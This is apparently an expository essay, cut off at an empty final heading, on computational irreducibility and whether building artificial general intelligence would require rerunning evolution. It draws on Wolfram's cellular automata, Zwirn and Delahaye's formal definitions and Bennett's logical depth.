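# Computational irreducibility and whether artificial general intelligence could require simulating evolution

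## What the argument says

A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the concept in the 1980s while studying simple computer programs, and has since applied it to physics, biology and human decisions. The idea suggests an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Human intelligence is the product of hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution. If that evolution is computationally irreducible, anyone who wants to build AGI may have to simulate something like it, using a similar amount of computation.

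In this discussion, a shortcut is a method that reaches the same result as a process with substantially less computation. For example, Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Kepler's laws give a good approximation to the orbit of a gas planet without modeling its individual molecules. Wolfram proposed that many processes have no such shortcut.

### Rules, rows and shortcuts

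His standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated in steps by a fixed rule that depends only on neighbouring cells. In the simplest version the grid is a single line, every cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and the colours of the cells to its left and right. Three cells in two colours make eight combinations, so a complete rule is a table with eight entries. With 1 for black and 0 for white, one such table is:

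| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell's next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 2^8 = 256 ways to fill in the bottom line. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading that line as a binary number, and 00011110 is 30, so this is rule 30. Starting from one black cell (drawn as #), it gives these rows:

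```
step 0    . . . . # . . . .
step 1    . . . # # # . . .
step 2    . . # # . . # . .
step 3    . # # . # # # # .
step 4    # # . . # . . . #
```

For instance, the middle cell turns white at step 2 because it and both its neighbours were black at step 1, which is the 111 case in the table.

Under rule 254, by contrast, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. A single black cell grows into a solid triangle, and after t steps the black cells are exactly those within t places of the centre. Finding a cell's colour at step one million therefore only requires checking whether its distance from the centre is at most one million. Rule 30 has no obvious formula of this kind. The obvious way to find the colour of its middle cell at step one million is to fill in the rows, which takes about half a trillion single-cell updates.

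However, an intricate picture is weak evidence of computational irreducibility. Under rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, which produces an elaborate pattern of nested triangles. The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured in, and anyone who knows this can work out the colour of a distant cell from the binary digits of its position. Someone who had seen only the picture might well have guessed that there was no such shortcut.

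### Irreducibility and computational equivalence

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, started from a correspondence between physics and computing. A physical theory describes a process as a computation that transforms initial data according to laws, and a computer is itself a physical system that obeys those laws. One can always find out what a physical system does by simulating each step, but it is an open question when a faster method exists. Wolfram later credited his cellular automaton experiments of the early 1980s with convincing him that undecidability (the existence of questions that no general procedure can answer in every case) is far more common than scientists had assumed.

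Wolfram gave the fullest statement of the argument in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), where he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". "Evolution" here means any system's development over time, not biological evolution, and confusing the two senses makes the argument about AGI seem more natural than it is. He contrasts irreducibility with chaos theory. A chaotic system is hard to predict because the forecaster lacks exact initial conditions, whereas an irreducible one takes a great deal of work to predict even when the forecaster has every fact. Wolfram suspects that the underlying rules of complex behaviour are often extremely simple, and that the difficulty lies in deducing their consequences.

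Wolfram's evidence in the book is partly pictorial. He shows three cellular automata side by side, each with three colours. Two are plainly repetitive, and he says the third "appears to be" irreducible. He also gives a more general argument from universality. A universal system is one that can emulate any other system, given a suitable starting state. Suppose some predictor could outrun a universal system every time. The universal system could then emulate the predictor, so the predictor would have to outrun itself, which is impossible. Wolfram concludes that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. This rules out a method that is faster on every input, but a particular run from a particular starting state may still have a shortcut.

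Wolfram proposed the principle of computational equivalence to extend the argument from universal systems to nature at large. *Computational Irreducibility*, a section of the book's twelfth chapter, states that above a rather low threshold, any real system shows essentially the same level of computational sophistication. If so, a scientist's brain and computer are no more sophisticated than a turbulent fluid, and have no extra ability that would let them work out what the fluid will do before it does it. The novelist Greg Egan explains in *Stephen Wolfram's Science* that there is often no faster way to find out what a program does than to run it, and that the same will hold for nature if nature is full of universal systems.

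The principle is a hypothesis, and the notion it supports, irreducibility, was loosely defined at first. Krumm and Müller note that Wolfram gave examples but no exact formal definition, which other researchers later tried to supply. The principle is also in tension with the argument about AGI. If nearly everything above a low threshold matches a brain in sophistication, then sophistication is common, and evolution hardly needed a vast search to reach it. Anyone who argues that general intelligence requires a lot of computation to produce must mean something narrower than sophistication, such as competence at the tasks by which people would recognise AGI.

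### Evolution as a search

Biological evolution works by variation and selection. Organisms make copies of themselves, the copies differ slightly, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Over many generations, this amounts to a search through possible organisms, although nothing directs it and it has no target. Computer scientists run the same procedure deliberately by writing a fitness function, which is the test used to choose which variants to keep, and letting a program copy, alter and select.

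A toy example shows how much selection can speed up a search. The search starts with a random string of 100 zeros and ones, whose fitness is the number of ones. Each try flips one digit chosen at random and keeps the change if the fitness goes up. On average, the string becomes all ones after about 450 tries, whereas blind guessing would need around 10^30. This speedup depends on a fitness function that rewards partial success. If the function distinguished only perfect strings from imperfect ones, a flip would count as an improvement only if it completed the string.

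Natural selection works through survival and reproduction rather than a test someone wrote, and it takes place in surroundings that include weather, food, disease and other evolving organisms. It shaped a genome that builds a brain, but that brain becomes an adult human mind only after years of learning among people who already know a great deal. The phrase "evolution produced general intelligence" therefore leaves out part of the process. How much of this process an engineer would have to reproduce depends partly on how capable a machine must be to count as AGI, which authors define differently. Matching experts at nearly every cognitive task is harder than matching a typical adult.

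### The premises

With these pieces in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Biological evolution produced general intelligence, in humans.
2. The process that did so is computationally irreducible: nobody could find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself used.
3. Nothing else produces general intelligence at much lower cost.
4. Therefore, building AGI means running something about as costly as evolution.

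The argument combines several people's ideas and has no canonical author. Wolfram contributed the notion of irreducibility and the suspicion that it is widespread in nature. He has also applied his methods directly to biology. *Computational irreducibility and minimal models of biology* (Wolfram, 2024) presents work on the computational foundations of biological evolution, with connections to machine learning. He is therefore a natural source for the second premise, but that does not make him a proponent of the third, which is about every possible way of building an intelligent machine and goes well beyond how hard evolution is to predict.

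The gap between those two premises is the weakest point in the argument as it stands, because a different process can reach the same product as an irreducible one with less computation. In the example of the 100-digit string, the program could take its "random" choices from the middle column of rule 30. If rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can tell which digits will still be wrong after 200 tries without running the automaton and the search. But the search produces 100 ones in a row, which someone who knew the answer could have typed at the start. Even someone who could see only the score could finish in 100 tries by flipping each digit once from left to right and keeping the improvements.

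The example is contrived, since its target is trivial and nobody has a comparable recipe for a mind. It shows only that premise 2 does not imply premise 3. The reverse implication does hold, because if nothing could produce general intelligence with less computation than evolution, then a formula for calculating evolution's outcome couldn't either. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on premise 3. Irreducibility rules out only one alternative to rerunning evolution, a formula that jumps straight to its results.

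In a paper on free will, Krumm and Müller propose a stronger notion than irreducibility, computational sourcehood, that might close the gap. They imagine a cook named John whose choice of breakfast depends on his memories of his late wife. A computer in a safe has a perfect scan of John and his apartment, and it correctly predicts what he will make. The question is whether the computer had to represent those memories or reached the answer by "completely unrelated means". Krumm and Müller conjecture, but did not settle, that a universal computer, one able to reproduce the output of any program, must for most programs do so through some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes.

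If the conjecture is true, though, and John stands for evolution, then a general-purpose predictor usually could not get evolution's exact output without going through evolution's steps. But a builder of AGI does not need that exact output. The human brain is one member of what may be a very large class of generally intelligent systems, and any member would do. The conjecture is about reproducing what a given program does on a given input. It does not establish how much computation it would take to find a different program that is good at the same tasks.

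An irreducible process can still be partly predictable. In rule 30, every row after the first begins with two black cells, as the drawing above shows, and this is easy to prove from the eight-case table, even if the middle column is hard to predict. Similarly, even if evolution is irreducible, that alone doesn't settle whether it is easy or hard to work out from evolution what a working design for general intelligence looks like.

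### Prediction, search and environment

People who cite irreducibility in discussions of AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The prediction claim is that no one can know what an intelligent system will do without running it. Wolfram comes close to asserting this about people. He strongly suspects that the brain's overall behaviour corresponds to an irreducible computation, and he uses this to explain why human will appears free although the brain's components follow definite laws. The claim may well be right, but it has no bearing on how hard a system is to build. Rule 30, for example, is a very strong candidate for unpredictable behaviour, yet it is one of only 256 rules of its type, so a programmer can find it by trying them all in an afternoon.

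The search claim, a more careful version of premise 3, is that no method can find a design for general intelligence with much less computation than evolution's search. It concerns finding the design, not how the finished system behaves, so either of the two claims could be true without the other. A design might take little computation to find and still be impossible to predict, like rule 30, or it might take an immense search to find and then behave with perfect regularity.

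The environment claim is that an evolutionary search works only in a world about as rich as the one in which animals evolved. If a sparse artificial world is enough, the simulation needs computation mainly for the creatures' nervous systems. If the claim is true, the simulation must also include something like the terrain, prey, rivals and accidents that made intelligence useful, and the physics alone could take more computation than the brains. The claim covers only what an evolutionary search would need, so it doesn't matter for AGI if the search claim is false and some quite different method works.

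When Wolfram himself applies irreducibility to AI, he is usually discussing prediction. Wolfram (2023) warns at the start of *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that any attempt to forecast the course of AI runs into irreducibility. In November 2024 he spent more than four hours discussing the risk of human extinction from AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The published outline of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) lists irreducibility twice, alongside limitations of intelligence about seven minutes in and alongside probabilistic prediction after an hour and three quarters. A listener's blog post, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), describes Wolfram's remarks on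 irreducibility as scattered throughout the discussion.

According to the programme's description, the discussion centred on Yudkowsky's case that advanced AI threatens humanity because its goals may diverge from human values, while Wolfram questioned whether such systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. Irreducibility is relevant here because, if nobody can know what a system will do without running it, no inspection beforehand can fully assure us that it is safe, and a confident forecast of catastrophe faces a similar obstacle. All of this concerns how AI systems behave once they are built, and no heading in the outline is about having to repeat biological evolution to build one.

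Critics of the search claim reply in two ways. The first is that engineers have methods that evolution lacked, and may reach general intelligence with far less computation. The second is that people can copy what already exists. Billions of working brains are available for study, as are artificial networks that now perform some of the same tasks, and researchers may be able to work out their designs without repeating the search that first produced them.

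## What has been proved about processes without shortcuts

Mathematicians have found shortcuts through many processes that look complex, and they have proved that no single method can predict every process. But nobody has yet proved that a particular simple process, such as rule 30, is irreducible in Wolfram's full sense. Biological evolution is much messier and has no equivalent of the eight-entry table that defines rule 30, so the premise that evolution is irreducible rests on analogy rather than proof.

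### Two processes with shortcuts

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) compares three ways of counting the bacteria in a colony that starts from one bacterium, where each bacterium divides in two every generation and none dies. The slowest method adds one for every bacterium present in each generation, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n. A faster method doubles the total n times. The fastest uses the formula 2^n, which repeated squaring can compute in about log n multiplications. For 1,024 generations, the three methods take more than 10^308 additions, 1,024 doublings and ten squarings, respectively.

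The doubling method passes through every generation, as the slowest method does, but is still an enormous shortcut. A process can therefore have a shortcut even if no formula jumps straight to the answer. The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to understand irreducibility as the lack of such a formula.

Rule 90, the automaton whose pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured in, has a formula as a shortcut. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd exactly when one of the two is odd and the other is even. Similarly, rule 90 turns a cell black exactly when one of its two neighbours was black and the other was white at the previous step. If the automaton starts from one black cell, the cell x places right of the centre at step t is therefore black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd, where k = (t + x)/2.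 This can be checked without calculating the coefficient, which is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1.

At step 5, for example, t is 101 in binary, so k can be 000, 001, 100 or 101, and the black cells are 3 and 5 places either side of the centre. At step 1,024, t is a 1 followed by ten zeros in binary, so k can only be 0 or 1,024, and the only two black cells are 1,024 places either side of the centre. Finding them by filling in every row would take over a million cell updates.

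In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) compare two ways of finding row n of rule 90. Simulating every row up to n takes a number of steps that grows as n², while writing down row n directly takes a number that grows as n. They find the same saving for rule 158, whose rows are simple repeating strings, but could see no direct method for rules 30 and 110.

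Rule 90 has its shortcut because it is additive. The pattern from two black cells is the two single-cell patterns laid over each other, with any cell that is black in both turned white. As a result, running the rule for 1,024 steps has the same effect as applying it once with the cells 1,024 places to the left and right of each cell in place of its immediate neighbors. The same is true for every other power of two, whatever the starting row.

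### Rule 30 and the prize questions

Rule 30 has almost the same formula as rule 90. Under rule 90, a cell's next colour is "left XOR right", where XOR gives black when exactly one of its two inputs is black. Under rule 30 it is "left XOR (cell OR right)". The OR makes rule 30 non-additive, because when the cell is black its right neighbour makes no difference. Nobody has found a shortcut for rule 30 or proved that none exists.

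Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about the middle column of the pattern that Rule 30 grows from one black cell. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* gives the questions as whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether each colour occurs equally often on average, and whether computing the column's nth cell requires "at least O(n) computational effort", which grows at least in proportion to n.

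The third question is the one about irreducibility, and even a yes would leave room for a very large shortcut. Filling in every row up to step one million takes about a trillion cell updates, or half a trillion if one skips the cells too far out to affect the middle cell. A yes would still allow a method that needs only a million operations, which is at least half a million times less work. It would establish irreducibility only if updating a whole row, however long, counts as a single step.

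Wolfram reports that the middle column does not start repeating in its first billion steps. Erica Jen proved decades ago that at most one column can become periodic in a rule 30 pattern grown from finitely many black cells, but the middle column could be that exception. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026, preprint) shows that no column of such a pattern ever becomes constant. The proof uses the fact that one column and everything to its right determine everything to its left. A column that stayed white or black forever would require black cells at every second position, infinitely far to the left, but a pattern that starts with finitely many black cells never has infinitely many. Whether a column can repeat with a period of two or more remains open, and Condrey explains why the method does not obviously extend to that case.

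There has been less progress on the other questions. The preprint *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if coin flips decide the starting row, every later cell is black with probability one half. The lemma it uses is false as stated, since a coin flip XORed with itself always comes out white, but the result follows from an older theorem. As the preprint acknowledges, the result does not apply to the single-cell start in the prize question. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of the step number and output the cell's colour. Any such machine for the middle column needs at least 8,191 states. This rules out small machines of this kind, but not more sophisticated programs.

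Das (2022) goes further in *Rule 30*, claiming an analytical solution to the periodicity question, and the self-published *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026) claims a "structural resolution" of the automaton. Neither claim seems to have been accepted, since Condrey still treated the periodicity question as open in September 2026.

### A formal definition

The prize questions concern one column of one automaton, but Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition of irreducibility that would cover any process that runs in steps. The natural first definition calls a process irreducible if the only way to know its nth state is to go through the n − 1 states before it. They show that this is too strict. For example, a program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap the colours back at the end. The program never goes through the original states, so rule 30 would count as reducible under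 this definition, even though the program does all the same work.

The opposite approach ignores the path and defines irreducibility by speed alone. Zwirn and Delahaye think this misses half of the idea, because a program might take as long as the process while doing something unrelated to it. They also need to disregard constant-factor savings, because a theorem about Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) shows that a redesigned machine can cut the running time by almost any constant factor. Only the rate at which the running time grows can matter.

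Their solution is to specify how far a program may stray from the original path. Let f(n) be the state of the process at step n. An enumerating program is one that, given n, writes out f(1), f(2), …, f(n) in order, as a simulation does. Let S(n) be the number of steps the most efficient enumerating program takes. A program M is an *approximation* of an enumerating program if:

- given n, M writes down intermediate results r(1), r(2), …, r(n) in order; and
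- one fixed program P turns each r(i) into f(i) in F(i) steps, where F(n) divided by S(n)/n tends to zero as n grows.

S(n)/n is the average amount of computation per step of the simulation, so the second condition requires the conversion to take much less computation than simulating one more step. The process is computationally irreducible if and only if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense. This means that any program that gets the right answers must pass through something very close to each of the process's own states.

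From this, Zwirn and Delahaye prove that irreducible processes have no shortcuts. If f is irreducible and a program M computes it in T(n) steps, then S(n) ≤ c·T(n) for some constant c and all large n. M can be modified to stop after each r(i), use P to write out f(i), and carry on. The modified program enumerates f, so its running time cannot grow more slowly than S(n). The interruptions take up a negligible share of that time, so M cannot be much faster than the modified program.

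Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later loosened the definition. If a sequence's odd entries come from an irreducible process and its even entries are all 1, half of its values are trivial to find, yet the sequence still seems irreducible in some way. Zwirn therefore calls a function strongly irreducible if a program must follow the path for every n, and irreducible if it must do so for infinitely many n.

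The theory lacks a proven example. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye listed rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number and 2^n written in base 10 among their candidates for irreducibility but did not prove that any qualifies. In *Explaining Emergence* (2023), Zwirn still describes the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem.

Some of the candidates have shortcuts. Repeated squaring reaches 2^n while skipping most of the smaller powers, and with a fast multiplication method it takes far fewer steps than writing them all out. Zwirn noted in a 2013 paper that a program computing 3^n need not go through all the earlier powers. The nth prime also has a shortcut, because mathematicians have long had ways to count the primes below a given number without listing them. If specialists in irreducibility can misjudge functions this familiar, a general impression that evolution has no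 shortcut is weak evidence.

### Universality and the limits of prediction

The best-known theorem about the limits of prediction is Alan Turing's proof that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers this result, known as the halting problem, the reading of irreducibility closest to what Wolfram has presented. No advance in technology will get around it, but it only rules out a single algorithm that covers every case. There may still be many algorithms that each handle a broad class of cases correctly, so scientists can accept Turing's theorem and continue to make predictions.

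The theorem applies to universal cellular automata, which can act as general-purpose computers. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is one of them. Given the right starting row, its moving patterns collide in ways that carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But the right starting rows are extremely hard to work out, and Cook's theorem does not imply that rule 110 is hard to predict from an arbitrary row. No such theorem exists for rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* describes proving rule 30 universal as "much more difficult" than the problem the prize was offered for.

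Turing's theorem is about what will ever happen. Simulation can always find the colour of a cell at a given step, so the only issue there is speed. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that this prediction task is P-complete for rule 110. This means that any problem with a reasonably fast algorithm (one whose running time grows as a power of the input's length) can be translated into a question about the colour of some rule 110 cell after some number of steps.

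A parallel computer with one processor per cell simulates a million steps of rule 110 in a million rounds. A dramatic shortcut would reduce that to some fixed power of 20, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million. If rule 110 had such a shortcut for every starting row, so would every problem with a reasonably fast algorithm. Most computer scientists doubt this because some problems seem to require doing one thing after another, but nobody has proved that any do. Neary and Woods's limit therefore depends on an unproved conjecture. It still allows smaller speedups, such as a sequential method that takes a million operations instead of a trillion.

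The time hierarchy theorem is an unconditional result that giving a computer somewhat more time always lets it solve some problems it could not solve before. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by much more than a factor of (log n)². Otherwise the faster machine could run the programs for those harder problems in less time than the theorem allows. This makes part of Wolfram's argument from universality rigorous, but the hard problems come from a special mathematical construction, and the theorem does not show that any natural process is one of them.

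A Turing machine can have a proven shortcut through parts of its run even when nobody knows whether it ever halts. According to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system on the Gemini language model to study very small machines, with six states and two symbols, whose halting is unknown. The system simulated the machines, looked for repeating structure, conjectured compact rules and checked its proofs in the proof-verification program Lean 4. For 11 machines with no documented analysis, it found and proved rules that cover many steps of computation at once, but nobody knows yet whether any of the 11 halts. The system looks for one kind of arithmetical pattern, so it may well miss other kinds of shortcuts.

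### Predicting the coarse picture

All these limits apply to exact prediction. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied what happens when the observer of an automaton gives up some detail. They coarse-grain the automaton by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and assigning each block a single colour, then look for a simpler automaton that correctly predicts the blocks. Running the original and then coarse-graining the result must give the same picture as coarse-graining first and then running the simpler automaton.

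For example, rule 146 turns a cell black if the cell and both neighbours were black, or if the cell was white and exactly one neighbour was black. From a random start, it produces an irregular pattern. The row can be divided into blocks of three, with a block counted as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128, which keeps a block black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black.

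The proof starts from the fact that three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier, which can be confirmed by checking the possible cases. A solid block of three black cells can therefore only come from nine black cells in a row, or three solid blocks, three steps earlier. Conversely, nine black cells in a row always leave a solid block after three steps. Rule 128 is trivial to predict because every black stretch shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

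This prediction is exact, but it leaves out most of the interesting behavior. Seven of the eight possible blocks count as white, so the coarse picture soon goes blank while the original continues its irregular activity. A similar worry applies to the example Tabatabaei Ghomi takes from Israeli and Goldenfeld, in which coarse-graining reduces rule 110 to rule 0. Under rule 0 everything turns white after one step, so the coarse picture predicts only that certain blocks never reappear.

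Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for most of the 256 elementary rules, including rule 110, even though it is universal. Zwirn pointed out in 2013 that these simplified versions omit small-scale details and that some automata, including rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore overstates the case in writing that irreducibility, however defined, disappears under a coarse-grained view. Whether it disappears depends on the rule, and a coarse-grained version is useful only if it keeps the details the observer needs.

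### How exact a prediction has to be

Coarse-graining is one part of Tabatabaei Ghomi's broader argument that irreducibility blocks only predictions of the highest standard. On his account, the halting problem rules out a predictor that works in all cases. Definitions based on growth rates, such as Zwirn and Delahaye's, guarantee that one method is faster than another only in the long run. In his example, a padded version of the doubling method for bacteria takes longer than the slowest method for the first ten generations, although its running time grows far more slowly. And where an exact answer is intractable, an approximate one may be quick to compute. In the travelling salesman problem, no known algorithm quickly finds the shortest route through a set of towns in every case, but many fast algorithms find good routes.

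Real predictions never meet the highest standard, and scientists grade them. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened. Lower scores are better. Over ten rainy days, a perfect and fully confident forecaster averages 0, and one who is always confidently wrong averages 2. A forecaster who thinks rain is more likely on six of the ten days averages 0.48 if she is 60% confident each time, and 0.66 if she is 90% confident. Irreducibility rules out a guarantee of scoring 0 in every case and for all time, but it does not determine how close to 0 a forecaster could get.

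Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that philosophers who define emergent phenomena as those that nobody can predict without simulation face a dilemma. If they require perfect prediction, every natural phenomenon counts as emergent, but if they accept ordinary scientific prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is unpredictable.

This seems right as a point about guarantees, but we can lack a proof that prediction must fail and still have no working predictor. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tests whether machine learning can supply one. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, giving it the top half of each pattern to continue. The network did well where the behaviour was simple. Elsewhere its predictions were often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small errors grew. An experiment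 with one network and one automaton cannot establish a general limit, but it shows that approximate prediction can be hard too.

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems are partly predictable. In the same essay he writes that any such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that someone can work out with limited effort. He believes science mostly consists of finding these pockets. A small example is that every row of rule 30 after the first begins with two black cells.

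John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, can run any algorithm, and no general method can determine whether a given starting pattern will die out. Some patterns are still easy to predict because they repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Game of Life' Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024) reports that researchers have found patterns with every possible period, the last two being 19 and 41. A pattern with period 41 looks the same at step one million as at step 10, because 10 is the remainder when a million is divided by 41.

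A pocket of reducibility can also appear late in a process. Zwirn's 2023 paper describes Langton's ant, which moves around a grid, turning left or right depending on the colour of the square it is on and changing that colour as it goes. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, then settles into a repeating cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line for ever. Finding its position at step one billion requires simulating the irregular phase, but the rest can be done by arithmetic.

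In Wolfram's view, scientists often cannot stay inside the pockets of reducibility, because they have to study nature as it is. Engineers have more freedom, because they can look for a design whose useful behaviour falls inside a pocket and ignore designs that would be harder to understand.

### From predicting a process to finding a design

The theorems partly support the prediction claim, that nobody can know what an intelligent system will do without running it. If the system can emulate any program, no method can predict exactly what it will do on every input and always do so faster than the system itself. This result assumes unlimited memory, which brains and computers don't have. The theorems also leave open whether someone could predict a particular system in the situations that matter, or learn something useful about all of its behaviour, such as an action it will never take.

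These results do not support the search claim, that no method can find a design for general intelligence with much less computation than evolution's search. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition applies to programs that must produce f(n) for every n. A design for a general intelligence is one finite object, and they note that the fastest program for any one finite result simply prints it. Finding out what to print is the part that takes a lot of computation, and irreducibility does not measure how much. They also tried defining irreducibility by Charles Bennett's logical depth, which measures how long a single object takes to compute from its shortest description. They rejected this because irreducibility depends on how successive states are related, so no single state has it.

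Search can even find universality, the property behind most of these theorems, with little effort. In the early 1990s, Wolfram wanted to know how simple a universal Turing machine could be. The simplest known at the time had seven states and four colours. He used a computer to search systematically and found a candidate with two states and three colours, which a 2007 proof confirmed was universal. There are only about three million machines of that size. Universality is a long way from intelligence, and a universal machine does nothing intelligent until someone supplies a suitable program. But unlike with rule 30, there is a proof that no method can predict this machine in general, and the machine was still easy to find.

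The search claim follows from irreducibility only with a further premise, perhaps that every procedure for producing a generally intelligent system must pass through something close to evolution's intermediate stages. This premise resembles Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, but theirs covers only programs that reproduce the original process's outputs, which a builder of AGI does not need to do. Results about learning a program from examples are more relevant to the search claim, because they concern how hard it is to find any adequate answer.

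## Theoretical arguments about the cost of finding an intelligent program

An argument for the search claim must cover every way of producing an intelligent program, including ways unlike evolution. The best theoretical support for the claim comes from logical depth, a measure that Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1988. An object's logical depth is the time a computer takes to produce it from its shortest description. Logical depth applies to single objects, such as a design for AGI, so it suits the search claim better than it suited Zwirn and Delahaye's attempt to define irreducibility.

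### Logical depth

The first million cells of rule 30's middle column can be written as a string of ones and zeros. A program of a few hundred bits can produce this string by growing the pattern from one black cell and printing the middle of each row, but it has to fill in about half a trillion cells. A much longer program could contain the million digits and print them in about a million steps. Any string can be printed this way, so Bennett needed a principled reason to discount such programs.

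Bennett's solution was to penalise programs that are longer than they need to be. In a later restatement, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. The program that contains the million digits could be compressed by nearly a million bits, because the short program generates the same digits. Bennett treats the programs for an object as rival explanations of how it arose, and each compressible bit as an ad hoc assumption. If no short program is much faster than filling in the rows, the column is around half a trillion steps deep, and any explanation in which it arose more quickly requires nearly a million bits of ad hoc assumptions.

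A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because they almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, so the program that simply contains and prints them can't be shortened much. An object is deep only when it has a short description and computing the object from that description takes a long time by any method.

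Depth is easy to overestimate. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett suggests that the second million digits of π may be deep, but notes that this is unproven. A laptop can now compute two million digits of π in seconds, so they can't be very deep. Logic provides proven examples, such as the infinite sequence that records which programs eventually halt. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) uses the depth of this sequence to derive further examples. Bennett notes that an unsolved problem in complexity theory prevents strong results of this kind for physical systems.

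The property that matters most for AGI is the slow-growth law, by which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. Thermodynamics allows the solution to turn into a bacterial culture, but in practice this does not happen quickly unless someone adds a bacterium. The flask then soon fills with bacteria, and the full flask is hardly deeper than the single bacterium was.

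The law holds because if one short program quickly produces y and another short program quickly turns y into x, running one after the other gives a short, fast program for x, so x is not deep. The full proof also has to handle coin tosses and the small overhead of joining programs. *Feasible Depth* shows that similar laws hold when depth is redefined for more limited kinds of computation, including machines with a fixed number of internal states, so the result does not depend on one definition.

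If every efficient design for general intelligence is deep, then no method, including selection, training and methods not yet invented, can quickly produce one from simple or random ingredients. This would supply the missing step between irreducibility and the search claim, because the law applies to every way of producing such a design, not just to repeating evolution's own steps. This is the strongest form of the argument, but its conclusion holds only if these designs are in fact deep and engineers do start from shallow ingredients.

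### Shallow designs and copied depth

Evolution's long history is not enough to show that intelligence is deep. Bennett points out that an object's depth may be much less than its age. Old rocks contain isotopes that show how long ago they solidified, but they are shallow if a computer can quickly simulate their ageing. He regards a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as a by-product of a long evolution, and a human genome is presumably deep for the same reason. But much of the genome's depth may relate to digestion or immunity. The argument requires every efficient design for general intelligence to be deep, including designs that no organism has used, and a deep human genome would be only one example.

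The search claim has to be limited to efficient programs, meaning those that behave intelligently within a reasonable time. A program that simulates a planet until something intelligent appears, then puts that creature in control, might be quite short, and someone could write it without much computation. Its design would be shallow, even though running it would take an immense computation. Bennett uses the word "ambitious" for such objects, which cause a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

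Even if all those programs are deep, engineers could copy the depth from something that already has it. Bennett says that copying a deep object, padding it or sending it through a noisy channel barely changes its depth, and that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. Deep objects also tend to make their surroundings deep. Engineers are products of evolution, and they work among books, tools and other people, so the slow-growth law doesn't limit how quickly they can build something intelligent from what they have.

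However, the depth they copy has to be of the right kind. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if every near-minimal program that computes y from x is slow. An AGI design might be deep relative to a genome, and then having the genome would save little of the work. He also calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to find a near-minimal program for it from the object itself, much as it is hard to recover a message from its encrypted form. If brains are cryptic in something like this sense, a complete scan of one could contain everything an engineer needs but take enormous effort to interpret. An exact copy of the brain might still work, although nobody would understand it.

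Nobody knows how much logical depth an efficient design for general intelligence must have, and the theory provides no practical test for it. According to Bennett, proving that a deep object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that a shallow object is shallow is impossible.

### Hutter and the number of wisdom

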